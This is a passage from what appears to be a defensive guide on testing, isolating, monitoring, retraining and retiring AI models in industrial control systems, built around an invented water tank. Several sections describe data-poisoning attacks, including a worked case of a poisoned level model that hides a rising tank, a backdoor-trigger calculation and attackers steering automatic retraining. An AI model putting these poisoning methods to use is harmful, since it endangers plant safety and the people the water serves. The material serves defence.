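CISA tells owners to test a model first on test equipment, where rough trials allow quick changes, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. The guidance doesn't define what counts as passing. The conditions below are one possible set for the invented water plant's anomaly detector. The team should agree on them before the first test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

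| Test | What it adds | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past data | The plant's own noise and habits | Alarm within 15 minutes for 19 of 20 inserted faults; at most one false alarm a week |
| 2. Simulation | A process that reacts to the fault | Alarm within 15 minutes for 95% of 1,000 varied faults |
| 3. Real PLC, simulated tank | Wiring, lost messages, timing | The PLC starts the pump at 2 m and stops it at 3 m whether the detector is running, overloaded or unplugged |
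| 4. Shadow mode | Live data | At most eight false alarms in eight weeks |
| 5. Advice to operators | Human reactions | In ten drills, the operator checks the depth independently and responds within ten minutes |
| 6. Limited control, if justified | Effects on the water | No command outside the limits; the fallback takes over in every drill |

An alarm within 15 minutes leaves the operator 24 of the 39 minutes between a stuck sensor and the safety switch.

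For the replay, the team trains the detector on older records and tests it on newer ones, because in the plant it will run on data newer than its training records. With a year of data, the team could train on January to September, set the threshold on October, and test on November and December. A random split would make the test too easy. No half-hour stretch should cross from one part into the next. A test on two winter months reveals little about how the detector would perform in a dry August, so the team should repeat the replay as more data arrives. The team should also use the replay to check whether the detector catches faults that the simple comparison of flows and level misses.

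The rest of a recording doesn't change when the team inserts a fault. If they insert a level stuck at 2.5 m, the recorded pump still stops when it originally did, because the real sensor was working that day. In a simulation, the PLC's program reads the false level and leaves the pump on. A simulator for one tank needs little more than the mass balance and realistic noise. Without the noise, tests will overstate the detector's performance.

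The third test, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, connects a real PLC to a computer that imitates the tank. The computer sends the PLC the current that a level sensor would send and reads the PLC's pump command. This test can reveal, for example, that the detector's requests for data slow down an old PLC. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when nobody needs to model physical effects, but they would miss such a slowdown.

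Shadow mode means running the model on live data while its outputs affect nothing. Eight weeks cover 1,344 pump cycles, enough to count false alarms. But at one real fault a month, that period would include only about two, so the team should keep inserting faults into the detector's copy of the live data.

Once the detector advises operators, its errors can affect what they do. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including their own senses. At the tank, that could mean opening the hatch and measuring the depth. Drills should include false alarms as well as real ones, because an operator who stops the pump at every alarm would pass a drill with only real faults.

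The detector does not need the sixth test because the PLC and the safety switch already stop the pump, and an alarm gives the operator time to act.

### Late, missing and poisoned data

While the pump is running, the water rises 3.3 cm a minute. If readings reach the detector ten minutes late, it has five minutes left to meet the 15-minute limit. The team should test delays of 1, 5, 10 and 20 minutes, and the detector passes if it withdraws its "normal" status whenever its newest reading is more than two minutes old. Delay does more harm when a model controls the pump. With a ten-minute delay, the model would stop the pump at 3.33 m instead of 3 m, and with a 24-minute delay the water would reach the safety switch first.

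Next, the team disconnects each sensor in turn, and then two at a time. If the supervisory software repeats the last value, a missing level reading looks like a stuck sensor, while a missing outflow reading can look normal for hours. The detector passes if it reports missing input within two minutes. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an "input guard" for this purpose, which checks the format, range and integrity of each reading before a model receives it.

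The team should also poison a copy of its own training data. In thirty days of records, 1% is 432 minutes, or about 14 half-hour stretches. The team replaces that many stretches with a stuck level reading, labels them normal, trains a throwaway detector on the altered data and runs the replay again. It then repeats the test with 3%, 5% and 10%, the amounts in the benchmark by Ozbek and colleagues, and with a level reading that rises by a few millimetres a day.

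This measures how much the detector deteriorates and whether the acceptance tests detect it. If a detector poisoned to ignore stuck sensors passes the replay, the tests would have missed real poisoning too, and the team needs more stuck-sensor faults in its reference set. A reasonable pass condition is that every poisoned copy either still meets the original limits or fails the tests. The team should do this on an isolated computer and delete the poisoned models afterwards so nobody can install one by mistake.

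The exercise covers only the kinds of poisoning the team thought of. A buyer can't run it on the vendor's pump-failure model, but can ask the vendor for the results of a similar test. Such tests seem to be rare. In the survey that Nozomi Networks co-sponsored, just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI models from manipulation or supply-chain compromise, and only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

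### What a good score proves

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a detector that scores once a minute produces 525,600 scores a year:

60 × 24 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alarms a year

With 12 real faults a year, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. To guarantee no more than one false alarm a week, even if none overlap, the plant needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. A month of validation data has about four normal scores above the threshold for that rate, too few to set that threshold reliably. The plant could instead require an alarm to last five minutes before showing it to the operator. This would remove brief alarms but use up five of the operator's 39 minutes.

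Missed faults are harder to measure. Suppose a vendor reports no misses in 3,000 independent trials. If the true chance of a miss is p, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The vendor has therefore shown that the detector probably misses fewer than one fault in 1,000, but not that it misses none.

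Safety engineers use stricter methods to set such limits. *AI at work* (2021) describes IEC 61508 as the basic standard for the functional safety of hardware and software, and IEC 61511 as the version for the process industry. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that rarely has to act, such as the tank's level switch, each level limits the average chance that the function fails when needed. For a function in frequent or continuous use, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table converts both limits into the amount of failure-free testing needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets them.

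| Level | Chance of failing when needed must be below | Trials without failure | Dangerous failures in continuous use must be below | Running time without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 30 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 300 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

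For a function that rarely acts, 3,000 trials without a failure just reach SIL 3 on paper, but in practice they prove much less. If all 3,000 are segments of data from one afternoon with a stuck sensor, they are nearly identical and amount to roughly one trial. Simulated faults count only as far as they resemble real ones. IEC 61508 also requires evidence about the hardware and the development process, so no number of trials is enough by itself. Retraining produces a different model, so the trials have to start again from zero.

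If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one trial out of 10,000, even 3,000 trials have a 74% chance of missing the backdoor.

Current detectors are also far from perfect. On clean data from the Singapore water-treatment testbed, the LSTM autoencoder missed 20% of attack records. Under SIL 1, a function must fail in fewer than 10% of the cases where it has to act. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a detector can miss some records of an attack and still raise an alarm during it, but they don't support using such a detector as a safety function.

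### What the safety standards allow

Mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report, usually called TR 5469, informs developers but doesn't set requirements. It discusses AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

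TR 5469 classifies a model by its use and its technology. Flehmig and colleagues explain that it has six usage levels. At A1, the AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system. At D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because the two are sufficiently separate. In technology class I, engineers can develop and review the model entirely with existing safety techniques. In class II they can do so only partly, and in class III not at all. Developers can use a model at level D because ordinary risk-reduction measures still apply.

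The tank's detector fits level D because the safety switch works without it. A model that controlled the pump would be harder to place at that level, even with the same switch, because its errors could trigger the switch more often.

Flehmig and colleagues designed their own system for level D. It forecasts how leaking hydrogen would spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches its lower flammability limit, about 4% in air. It does this whatever the forecast, so a bad forecast can't disable it. But the forecast and the shutdown can use the same sensors, and a falsified reading could cause errors in both. The tank's level switch avoids this weakness because it senses the level itself. Flehmig's team tested the forecasts on releases in an open-ended channel, not on a ship, so the work illustrates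 the design more than it proves it.

Level D also permits models that keep learning in service. That is reasonable for safety certification, but it gives a patient attacker a way to poison the model. ISO/IEC separately objects that continued learning moves a model away from the behaviour engineers tested. The plant should therefore freeze the model before the first test and treat any later change as a new version.

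ISO/IEC is developing a successor that sets requirements, the technical specification TS 22440, under the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Its first part, on requirements, became a registered project in May 2024. Voting on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development. Plant operators who want to use a model in a safety function can therefore use TR 5469 to judge the risk, but can't yet certify the model against TS 22440.

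CISA says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. That is not a ban, but the arithmetic above makes an exception hard to justify. A language model's answers can also vary from one attempt to the next, and earlier trials no longer apply once the vendor updates the model remotely.

### Keeping the model outside the control network

If a plant pushes data out instead of letting the AI system in, CISA recommends that data entering a business network travel one way through a staging buffer, a holding area where staff can audit it. In the invented plant, the historian would send three readings a minute to the buffer, and the detector's server would collect them from there.

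The server should be in its own network zone, with a firewall that allows only this transfer. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* that zones and the permitted connections between them are among the priorities of CISA's April 2026 guide to zero trust. These measures can't stop poisoned data that travels over a permitted connection, however. If the vendor needs to service the server, it should connect through the plant's existing remote-access gateway, with approval each time.

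The alarm still has to reach the operator. CISA's ideal is to show AI monitoring on the operators' existing screens, but that requires a path back into the control network, which its advice on data flows is meant to avoid. A small plant can put a separate screen in the control room and connect it only to the detector's zone. It could also use a relay that can signal only "alarm" or "no alarm". An intruder on the server could then suppress a warning or raise a false one, but couldn't send the PLC a command.

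When a model influences control, it is safer for a program on the plant's side to fetch the model's output, a single number, from the buffer, check it and pass it to the PLC. The AI server then never opens a connection into the control network, and an intruder who takes over the server can influence one value instead of the whole PLC.

### Output limits and a controller that takes over

The check on that number can be simple. In Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), Michael Hoffman of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits and capping how fast values can change. He also recommends flagging anything outside the normal operating range and having a person approve safety-related changes. Control systems already check what operators type, so much of this applies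 an existing practice to a new source of commands.

TR 5469 suggests three designs that a plant can combine: a backup that doesn't use AI, a supervising function that keeps the model's actions within safe limits, and several models whose outputs the system compares. For one small tank, the first two are enough.

Suppose the owner considers a third model, a level model, because the level sensor is noisy. The model would estimate the water depth from the sensor and the two flows, and the PLC would use the estimate to start and stop the pump. The checking program rejects any estimate outside 0 to 4 m. It also rejects any rise faster than 4 m an hour, because the pump can't raise the water faster than that even if customers draw nothing.

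The backup is a second small controller with a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank. It overrides the PLC to stop the pump at 3.3 m or start it at 1.5 m, then runs the pump by those two levels until a person hands control back. If it returned control automatically, the plant could switch back and forth between the model and the backup for hours. A program with two limits is short enough for an engineer to verify formally, which isn't practical for most neural networks. The backup also protects customers when a model overestimates the level and would let the tank run dry, which the safety switch at 3.8 m can't prevent.

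### Tracing a poisoned level model

An attacker with access to the historian has altered the records used to train the level model. After two quick pump starts, the model's estimate now rises at a third of the true speed. The attacker causes those starts when the water is at 2 m. The true level then rises 2 m an hour and the estimate 0.67 m an hour, so the tank will overflow after 60 minutes, when the PLC's estimate of the level is still only 2.67 m.

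| Barrier | What happens | Does it stop the overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| One-way export | The false records left the plant over the permitted route | No |
| Network zones | The estimate arrives over the permitted connection | No |
| Limits on size and speed | Every estimate is between 2 and 3 m and rises slowly | No |
| Operator | The screen shows 2.43 m after 39 minutes, a common level | No |
| Backup controller | Its own sensor shows 3.3 m after 39 minutes, and it stops the pump | Yes |
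| Safety switch | It would have cut the pump's power at 3.8 m, after 54 minutes | Only if the backup had failed |

The backup works because it measures the water level directly. If the owner had saved money by feeding it the model's estimate instead, it would have received a reading of 2.6 m after 54 minutes and done nothing. The safety switch would then have been the last barrier, six minutes before the overflow.

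The limits would have stopped a cruder attack, such as a sudden estimate of minus 1 m, but they can't detect a plausible false value. If the attacker hadn't also falsified the flow readings, comparing the estimate with them would have shown a gap of 0.3 m after about 14 minutes, when the true level was only 2.45 m.

### The case for letting a model control

Some companies already let AI write to control systems, although CISA advises owners to limit this. Help Net Security reports that in a SANS survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents were unsure whether theirs could. A typical system involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and SANS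 found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. These figures don't measure whether AI with write access works safely.

In March 2022, the control-systems maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that a model had controlled distillation at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. The model used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't manage the process. After a year of operation, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system for regular use in 2023.

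This is a serious argument against a blanket rule. Without the model, a person would have turned the valves by judgement, and people also make mistakes. TR 5469 similarly states that AI may offer new ways to reduce risk. Flehmig and colleagues mention image analysis as a task that conventional safety controllers may not handle reliably.

But the account comes from the companies that built and used the system, and the record is short by the standards of functional safety. Even if nothing went wrong in 35 days, the true failure rate could be as high as one every 12 days at 95% confidence. A year without failures would lower that limit to one every four months. Such a record can justify letting a model control a process within tight limits and with an independent safety system behind it, but not replacing that safety system. A model would also add much less at the tank, because a simple PLC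 program already controls its level well.

### When a person has to approve

If a model only makes recommendations, CISA suggests sending them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If the model updates control logic, CISA suggests setting points at which a person must step in, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

Having an operator approve every command would not work at the tank. The pump starts and stops 24 times a day, so the operator would have to approve 17,520 commands a year. If nearly all of them are correct, the operator will soon approve them without checking them. Approval is more useful for rare decisions, such as widening the model's limits or returning control to the model after the backup has taken over.

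The approver also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. In the example above, an operator who saw only the model's estimate of 2.43 m would have approved keeping the pump on. If the same screen had also displayed the pressure sensor's reading, the operator would have seen 3.3 m.

Plant staff often approve field changes and after-hours remote access by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice. One in five respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats had encountered deepfake-assisted deception aimed at site personnel. The operator should therefore call back on a known number before approving anything that affects the pump.

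Whether safety standards apply to an AI system can also depend on whether a person can override it. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that an AI system with safety tasks needs a safety integrity level like any other control system, but that an assistance system normally doesn't if a person can always override it. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), by contrast, includes decision-support tools whose errors may affect safety among the systems IEC 61508 can cover. The second position is safer for a plant, because an operator can override the level model at any moment but has no reason to do so while the screen shows a normal level.

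### Falling back, and for how long

CISA wants owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems, and to add AI failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass the model. For example, the plant could switch off the tank's detector if it produces no score for five minutes or raises more than three false alarms in a week, and fall back on the simple comparison of flows and level. If the level model fails, the backup controller runs the pump, so neither failure requires anyone to operate the pump by hand.

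Operators need to run a plant by hand when the conventional automation fails too, as it might after a wider cyberattack. Survey results suggest that few plants are ready for this. In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, which its author, Jason Christopher, presented on 10 November 2026, 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain critical operations by hand for more than 48 hours. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), SANS surveyed 696 practitioners about sustaining safe production without centralised control. Another 34% called themselves partially capable, and 40% did not know. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* gives the same 15% and 40%.

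The question was about losing central control, not an AI model. A plant that can't run by hand for two days may still manage without its detector indefinitely, so the 15% understates how many plants could safely switch off their AI. The 40% who didn't know may be the more useful figure, because plants can reduce it by testing. Industrial security chiefs were more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if office IT failed completely, and 62% expected to run temporarily on manual controls. SANS cautions that this group of chiefs was small.

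Earlier surveys found higher percentages, but they covered less demanding preparations. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports that 61% of water facilities had tested and confirmed manual operation without their usual control screens, but it doesn't mention a 48-hour period. In 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. The three results don't show a decline, because having a plan, passing a test and operating manually for two days are different measures.

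A week after Christopher's presentation, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argued that resilience should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. Among organisations that did this and included industrial systems in their recovery plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are self-assessments, and better-run organisations may simply test more. Still, leaders said that their exercises required plant managers and frontline staff, the people who know whether a valve can be turned, only 58% of the time.

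A rehearsal at the tank would quickly show how hard it is to copy the PLC by hand. The operator would have to start the pump 48 times and stop it 48 times in two days, which is one action every half hour, day and night. If the operator misses a start at 2 m, the tank runs dry in an hour. It would be easier to leave the pump on and partly close the inlet valve until the inflow matches the 3 m³ an hour that customers draw. If the match is off by 0.1 m³ an hour, the level drifts by only 7 cm an hour, and a tank at 2.5 m takes more than 19 hours to reach the safety switch. Demand changes during the day, so someone would still have to check the level every hour or two. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk, so the right valve position should be on a card next to the pump.

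## How should a model be monitored, retrained and retired?

A model can pass every test in June and give poor answers by December because its parameters stay fixed while the plant changes. This drift usually has ordinary causes. The table gives four examples from the invented water plant.

| Cause | Example | Effect on the tank's anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Worn equipment | The pump delivers 5.7 m³ an hour instead of 6 | Scores rise slightly whenever the pump runs |
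| Recalibrated sensor | The outflow meter reads 5% higher from one day to the next | The flows no longer match the change in level |
| New raw material | Water from a new source clogs the inlet filter | Inflow falls between filter cleanings, a pattern missing from the training data |
| Changed set point | Operators raise the pump's stop level from 3 m to 3.2 m | Every level above 3 m looks abnormal |

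The materials in some plants can vary constantly. Kravchik and colleagues mention a model that predicts mass flow in an industrial boiler and needs retraining because the feeding process isn't standardised.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. Summer demand causes recurring drift, and the best remedy is a training set that covers a full year.

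Some drift leaves the readings looking normal. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar behaviour becomes more or less frequent, from concept drift, in which the behaviour itself changes. Suppose the crew starts fitting pump seals from a new supplier that cause much less vibration before they fail. The vibration readings still look healthy, but they no longer mean that the pump will last 30 days. Comparing predictions with actual failures would reveal this, but slowly, because a single pump rarely fails. The crew should therefore tell whoever maintains the model about new parts and suppliers.

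### One test for sudden change and one for slow change

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a process changes. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, describes two that companies often run together. A Shewhart chart uses each value on its own and suits large, sudden changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations and suits slow or persistent changes.

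Suppose the tank's inflow while the pump runs averages 6.00 m³ an hour, and the daily averages have a standard deviation of 0.05. A Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations accepts any daily average between 5.85 and 6.15. If a technician fits a new flow meter that reads 5.70, the chart raises an alarm on the first day.

If wear reduces the daily average to 5.94, the Shewhart chart is unlikely to react. The CUSUM chart keeps a running total:

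new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 6.00 − daily average − allowance)

The allowance is half the change the plant wants to detect, so for a change of one standard deviation it is 0.025. Each day at 5.94 adds 0.035 to the total, which reaches 0.245 after seven days and 0.280 after eight. With an alarm limit of 0.254, the alarm sounds on day eight, when the pump has lost only 1% of its flow. According to Bourazas's table, this limit produces one false alarm in 1,000 days on average.

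That figure holds only if one day's value doesn't depend on the day before. In an example by Bourazas with moderately correlated values, a chart designed to raise one false alarm every 200 readings raised one every 38. Minute-by-minute tank levels are far too correlated for the chart. Daily averages are safer, and a plant can also apply the chart to a forecasting model's errors.

The plant should run the same charts on the model's outputs, such as the detector's average daily score. The target must stay fixed so that a slow attack can't move it. Neither chart identifies a cause, so someone still has to inspect the pump and the meter.

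### Stale models and poisoned updates

The NSA regards drift as natural and expected, and tells operators to update models regularly with current data. But each update could also train the model on false readings, so operators have to weigh the risk of an outdated model against the risk of a poisoned one.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this problem in *Where Does Detection Fail?* by running five detectors on three industrial datasets, including the Singapore water-treatment recordings. They left the detectors unchanged and updated only the reference, a statistical description of each detector's normal errors, so their results apply to full retraining only by analogy.

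The old reference was clearly out of date for the Singapore data. With a threshold that should have flagged about 1% of normal records, four of the five detectors flagged 78% to 80% of them. The fifth flagged 1.3%, so the amount of drift depended on the detector as well as the plant.

Updating the detectors did not reliably help. The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack record scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average AUC was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 when the team updated every detector, and 0.809 when it updated only those whose typical error score had risen to more than ten times its expected value. All eight detector-dataset pairs below that limit got worse when updated, with the AUC of one falling from 0.887 to 0.518.

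Part of the damage came from attack data entering the reference data. One attack lasted ten hours, and the updates used the previous 12 hours of data. Pausing updates while alarms were frequent prevented much of the loss for one detector but not for another. Shi and colleagues chose when to update after seeing each whole recording, which a working plant can't do. Their rule also worked poorly on short batch processes. Even so, the results are a good reason not to update a detector that shows no sign of drift.

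The table compares the main policies.

| Policy | Risk of going stale | Risk of poisoning through new data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | High, and grows with each change in the plant | None, though any poison in the original data stays |
| Scheduled retraining with checks | Moderate, up to one interval | Moderate, because people check each batch first |
| Retraining when a drift test raises an alarm | Low for changes that the test detects | Moderate with checks, high if automatic |
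| Continuous learning | Lowest for real changes | Highest, because readings change the model before anyone checks them |

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares the accuracy and efficiency of the first three kinds of policy. A plant must also consider attackers, who can trigger a drift alarm deliberately. If the alarm starts retraining automatically, the attacker supplies the training data and chooses when the model is retrained.

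The retraining interval also matters, because more frequent retraining gives an attacker more chances to shift what the model accepts as normal. If each retraining let an attacker shift the accepted tank level by another 2 cm, nightly retraining would allow 60 cm in a month, while quarterly retraining would allow 8 cm in a year. Keeping the schedule secret adds little protection because, as Kravchik and colleagues point out, an attacker can estimate the longest likely interval and space the false readings further apart than that.

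Continuous learning can also fail without an attacker. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a self-updating malware detector that got worse because it was learning from its own unverified labels. For the tank, the best policy is to keep the detector fixed, review it every three months, and retrain it only when someone can explain why the plant has changed.

### A retraining procedure

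Suppose operators raise the pump's stop level to 3.2 m on 1 June. The detector now flags the top of nearly every pump cycle, about 20 times a day. The team retrains it in seven steps:

1. State the reason. The request names the new stop level and the work order that authorised it. If nobody can find a physical cause for the drift, the team investigates the readings and doesn't retrain.
2. Freeze and check the data. The team copies the June records to read-only storage, runs the mass balance on both the historian's records and the finished training file, and compares the level with depths measured by hand. It then computes a hash of the file.
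3. Compare the old and new models. Both run on the reference set and on every known fault case.
4. Get a process engineer's approval. The engineer should know the tank, should not have trained the model, and should look at plots of the new records as well as the scores.
5. Run the new model in shadow mode for at least two weeks while the old one stays in service. Someone examines each case where they disagree.
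6. Sign the release. The signed package contains the model, its threshold, its data-scaling settings and the hash of its training file.
7. Test the way back. Before the release, the team switches to the new version and back again, and checks that the old version still gives its old scores.

In the third step, the team should compare the old and new models' results case by case, because models with the same total score can miss different faults. If both catch 19 of 20 known faults, the new one may still miss a stuck sensor that the old one caught. The team should reject the new model if it misses an important fault that the old one caught.

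An updated model can fit normal data better and still catch fewer attacks. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable component to one detector and reduced its prediction error on normal data by 27%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of attack records it caught fell from 67% to 50% when the reference was recalculated for the new version, but rose to 72% with the old reference. A team therefore has to test the model, reference and threshold together, exactly as it will install them.

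In this example, the previous version of the model is a poor fallback because it flags every level above 3 m. The team should keep it for investigations but fall back on the simple comparison of flows and level.

The owner can't check the training data behind a vendor's model but can still require a reason for the update and carry out the last five steps. NSA wants validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, so a vendor should have test results to share.

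### Who may change the reference set?

An attacker who can edit the reference set can make a poisoned model pass. If the attacker labels readings from a stuck level sensor as normal, a detector that ignores the fault scores better than one that raises an alarm.

The reference set still has to change with the plant. After 1 June, it needs normal cycles that reach 3.2 m and examples of sensors that stick between 3 m and 3.2 m. At the invented plant, the process engineer could propose each change, with evidence from outside the historian, and a second person could approve it. The developer who trains the model would be allowed to run the tests but not edit them. A plant with too few staff could ask a neighbouring utility or an outside engineer to approve changes.

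The team should keep every original case in the reference file, marking any that are outdated and recording why. An offline copy of the file, with its hash recorded on paper, would make later edits detectable. The team should also test a new model on the old reference set before using the revised set, and explain every result that differs. Otherwise, one person could change both the model and the test at the same time, and the report would show only a pass.

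Developers can also accidentally make the reference set a less reliable test. If they try 50 versions of a detector and keep the one with the best reference score, they have partly fitted the detector to those cases. A few fault cases that the developers never see give a fairer final check.

### What to log

Months after an event, an investigator may need to know why no alarm sounded at 03:20 on a particular night. To answer that, the plant needs these records:

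- the raw readings, with the original timestamps, and the cleaned values that the model received
- missing, late or repeated readings
- the score, the threshold and whether an alarm sounded
- the hashes of the model, its settings and the software that ran it
- the training file, reference set and approvals behind that version
- what the operator saw, did and wrote in the shift log
- every change to accounts, labels, export programs and thresholds

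CISA adds that an AI system should appear in logs under its own identity, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. An investigator could then tell whether the detector or an operator silenced an alarm.

A small detector's log takes little storage. One entry a minute makes 525,600 entries a year, or about 105 MB at 200 bytes each, so the plant can keep them for the detector's whole life. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, which may be too short to investigate slow poisoning. Once a year, someone should pick an old alarm and try to reproduce its score from the stored files. If the score differs, some part of the record is missing or wrong.

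### Working through a suspected poisoning

CISA leaves the steps for responding to a suspected poisoning to the owner. The tank can show what they might be.

The team followed the retraining procedure after the June change, except that it ran the mass balance on the historian's records instead of the finished training file and added no stuck-sensor cases above 3 m to the reference set. It released version 5 of the detector on 1 August. On 14 September, the safety switch cut the pump's power at 3.8 m. The screen had shown 3.1 m for 21 minutes, and the detector had raised no alarm.

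The operator first makes the plant safe. The pump stays off while someone measures the depth through the hatch. A tank at 3.8 m can supply customers for almost two hours, which gives the crew time to fit a spare level sensor or prepare to run the pump by hand. The team switches the detector off and starts the simple comparison of flows and level.

Next, the team preserves the evidence. It stops all retraining and automatic deletion, then copies the historian's records, the training files, every model version, the PLC's program and the access logs. It hashes the copies and keeps the old sensor. Nobody reinstalls or cleans a computer before this is done, unless safety requires it.

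The team then looks for the last trustworthy dataset. Version 4 raises an alarm on the recorded event, but this proves little because it flags every level above 3 m. The team then compares version 5's training file with the historian and finds 14 half-hour stretches of a flat level at 3.1 m that the historian doesn't have. According to the change log, someone edited the export program on 12 June. The file's hash is still correct because the team computed it after the export.

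The team tests whether those stretches caused the failure by training a throwaway detector without them and replaying the event. This detector raises an alarm after ten minutes, which is strong evidence that the stretches were the cause. The historian's June records pass the mass balance and agree with the hand measurements, so the team can use them again after a fresh export. If the records had failed these checks, the team would have gone back to version 4's dataset and checked that too.

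The team rebuilds the detector on a clean computer, from verified data, with a restored export program and new passwords, instead of continuing to train version 5. The new version goes through all seven steps, and the team adds the September event to the reference set. The simple comparison would have raised an alarm within nine minutes, so it can stay on permanently beside the new detector.

Finally, the team checks what version 5 influenced. It was in service for 45 days and produced about 64,800 scores. Replaying the readings from that period through the rebuilt detector shows which alarms operators should have seen. The team also looks for decisions made because there was no alarm, such as postponing a sensor inspection. Every other file that the export program has produced since 12 June is suspect, including any pump records sent to the vendor, so the team warns the vendor.

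The plant should take the same steps whether the edit to the program was an attack or a programming mistake, and shouldn't wait to find out which.

### Old controllers and short-lived software

A controller bought in 2026 may run until 2041. If the plant replaces the detector's computer every five years, the controller will outlast three computers, and the libraries that run the model may lose support even sooner.

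When the owner buys the model, the contract should state how long the vendor will supply security fixes and what the owner receives if the vendor closes. The plant should keep its training data and reference set in a simple, documented format that other software can read. A small autoencoder is mostly multiplication and addition, so an engineer with the parameters and a description of the network could rebuild it in another programming language.

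Updating the software that runs a model can change the model's outputs even when its parameters stay the same. After each update, the team should run a fixed set of readings through the old and new installations and compare the scores. Keeping the old software avoids such changes but leaves known security holes open. Running it on an isolated server with one-way data flow can reduce that danger for a while. A plant that can neither update nor isolate the software should retire the model.

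### Keeping operators able to work without it

Staff who rely on a model can also lose the skills they need for the fallback. If the tank had 12 real faults a year and the detector caught 80% of them first, staff would have only 2.4 faults a year to notice unaided, or fewer than one for each of three operators.

CISA recommends clear written procedures for interventions and incidents. The plant could also switch off the detector's screen for one shift a month and insert a harmless fault into a training display for the operator to find from the flows and level. If the average time to find the fault rises from 8 minutes to 20 over a year, the plant needs more practice sessions, even if the detector works perfectly.

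### Retiring the model

Good reasons to retire a model include the end of software support, a rebuilt process, and a simpler method that finds the same faults. The team should first switch the model off for several weeks while the fallback runs and logging continues. This can reveal a forgotten dependency, such as a weekly report that uses the model's scores.

The team then removes the model's accounts, firewall permissions, remote access and operator screens, because an intruder could use an abandoned server that still has a valid password. If the old detector selected training data for its replacement, the team should check that data again, because the old detector's mistakes can carry over to the new one.

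A retired model needs careful deletion because it can retain traces of the plant's flows and operating hours. NSA recommends securely erasing drives before anyone reuses or discards them, for example by overwriting the data or destroying the key to an encrypted drive. The owner should ask the vendor to delete its copies of the plant's records and of any model adapted to them, and to confirm the deletion in writing.

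The plant should keep some of a retired model's files, since someone may discover a poisoned dataset a year later. It can store one encrypted, offline copy of the final model, its training file, the reference set and the logs. The retirement record should name the person who holds the key and the date on which that person must destroy the copy.
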